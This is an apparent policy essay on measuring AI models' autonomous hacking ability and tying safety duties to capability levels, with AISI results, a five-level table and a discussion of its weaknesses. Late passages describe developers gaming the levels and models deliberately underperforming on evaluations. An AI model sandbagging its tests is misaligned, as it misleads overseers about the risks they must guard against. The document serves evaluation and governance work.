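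Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends. Growing from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt, about seven months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were an exception or part of a faster trend. A company that had used either rate to schedule new safeguards would have been more than a year late.

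### When the tasks are too easy

AISI's longest separate task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. If a model solves all of these, we can tell that its time horizon is long, but not how long it is or how quickly the model's reliability would fall on longer tasks.

AISI keeps the horizon measurable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens and using simple scaffolding. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit allows a fair comparison between models but understates what they can do.

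Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes many hours of expert work. If three experts each spent 100 hours on one task, AISI would need 300 hours of skilled work to time it. Ten such tasks would need 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work, and the models might have improved several times over by then.

Counting the steps or stages a model completes on a cyber range is another continuous measure, and it covers linked attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range, but it completed 16 steps on average, which a yes-or-no result would have hidden. In Booz Allen Hamilton's first tests of 18 American and Chinese models, only one model completed the full attack, but four gained full control of the network's domain, the system that manages its accounts. Four others got as far as lateral movement, and all but one broke in.

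Step counts can't distinguish between models that complete every step, and Zero Energy has no official steps to count. Time and cost can still distinguish between models. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model cost less than half as much. For an attacker with many targets, the savings in time and money could matter as much as a higher success rate.

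### Different duties at different levels

The main objection to any graded measure is that duties are yes-or-no. A company either releases a model or holds it back, and either requires identity checks or doesn't. Somebody still has to choose where on the scale each duty begins, and that choice raises the same arguments about definitions.

Duties don't all have to begin at the same level. A company can attach light duties to low levels and demanding ones to high levels, so that a mistake at any one threshold matters less. OpenAI already does this with two levels, High and Critical. A rating can also inform a decision without settling it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an AI agent one level for what it can do and another for how much autonomy an organisation allows it, and the first doesn't automatically determine the second. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside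 body could test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate whenever they changed the agent's tools or environment.

A mapping for hacking might look like the one below. Evaluators would test each model with its safeguards off and without human help. Each level would keep the duties of the levels before it and add new ones.

| Level | What the model can do | Added duty |
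|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete separate tasks only | Publish the results, tools and token budgets |
| 2 | Link several steps on a weakly defended network | Monitor every test that gives the model tools |
| 3 | Take over a weakly defended network in at least half of runs | Filter for misuse and link activity across accounts |
| 4 | Take over a hardened network in at least one run in ten | Limit the riskiest uses to vetted people and strengthen protection against theft |
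| 5 | Take over a hardened network with active defenders in at least half of runs | Hold back release until outside experts have reviewed the safeguards |

Published results would put Opus 4.6 at Level 2, GPT-5.6 Sol at Level 3 and GPT-6 Astra at Level 4. They don't show whether Astra would reach Level 5, because Zero Energy has no active defenders. The low levels would have been useful in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real organisations. The monitoring duty at Level 2 would have covered that version if Anthropic had applied the duty before it knew the model's level.

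A more serious weakness is that the scale can rank a model low despite its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview has that skill, but with 3 successes in 10 in April, it would have been at Level 2, which calls for monitored tests but no limits on who can use the model. Magpie, which can't carry a plan from one machine to the next, might be at Level 1. A scale of autonomy therefore needs a separate measure of exploit development with its own duties, and the company would apply whichever duties were stricter.

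Developers could game the levels most easily if the levels applied to products. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent which needs one simple approval may carry much the same risk as one that needs none. A developer could add an approval button and move its product from L5 to L4 without making anyone safer. The mapping avoids this by testing models without human help, but developers could still lower a model's level in other ways. A developer could set a token limit so low that every run stopped before the model could finish, so no run would reach Level 3. It could also build an unusually difficult range and call it weakly defended. Both tricks would be harder if outside testers used their own ranges and runs had to continue until the results stopped improving.

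A model might also distort the result by underperforming on purpose. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, although it had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Evaluators would need to check for it before accepting a low autonomy level.

**False precision** is harder to remove. Suppose a model's true success rate on a weakly defended network is 40%, which is below the line for Level 3. In ten runs, it would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and reaching Level 3 by luck. A model with a true rate of 60% would have a 17% chance of missing the level. The two versions of Mythos Preview fall on opposite sides of the line, but there are too few results to show that their true rates do. With 100 runs, both kinds of error would fall to 3% or less. That would cost about $8,500 at AISI's estimate of $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6, which any company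 that builds such models could afford.

More levels don't necessarily mean more information. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) graded 47 AI systems for attack and put 39 at Level 3. If a safety scale clustered models like that, the same duties would apply to most of them, and the scale would work much like a single trigger.

Models can also improve suddenly, as OpenAI's did on Zero Energy, or pass through several levels quickly. Suppose a company set its levels at time horizons of one, four and 16 hours. Each level is two doublings above the last, so the company would have 16 months between levels if the horizon doubled every eight months, but only 9.4 months if it doubled every 4.7. It also couldn't confirm that a model had reached the 16-hour level if its longest test task took 12 hours. The company would therefore have to prepare the safeguards for each level by the time a model reached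 the level below, and perhaps earlier.
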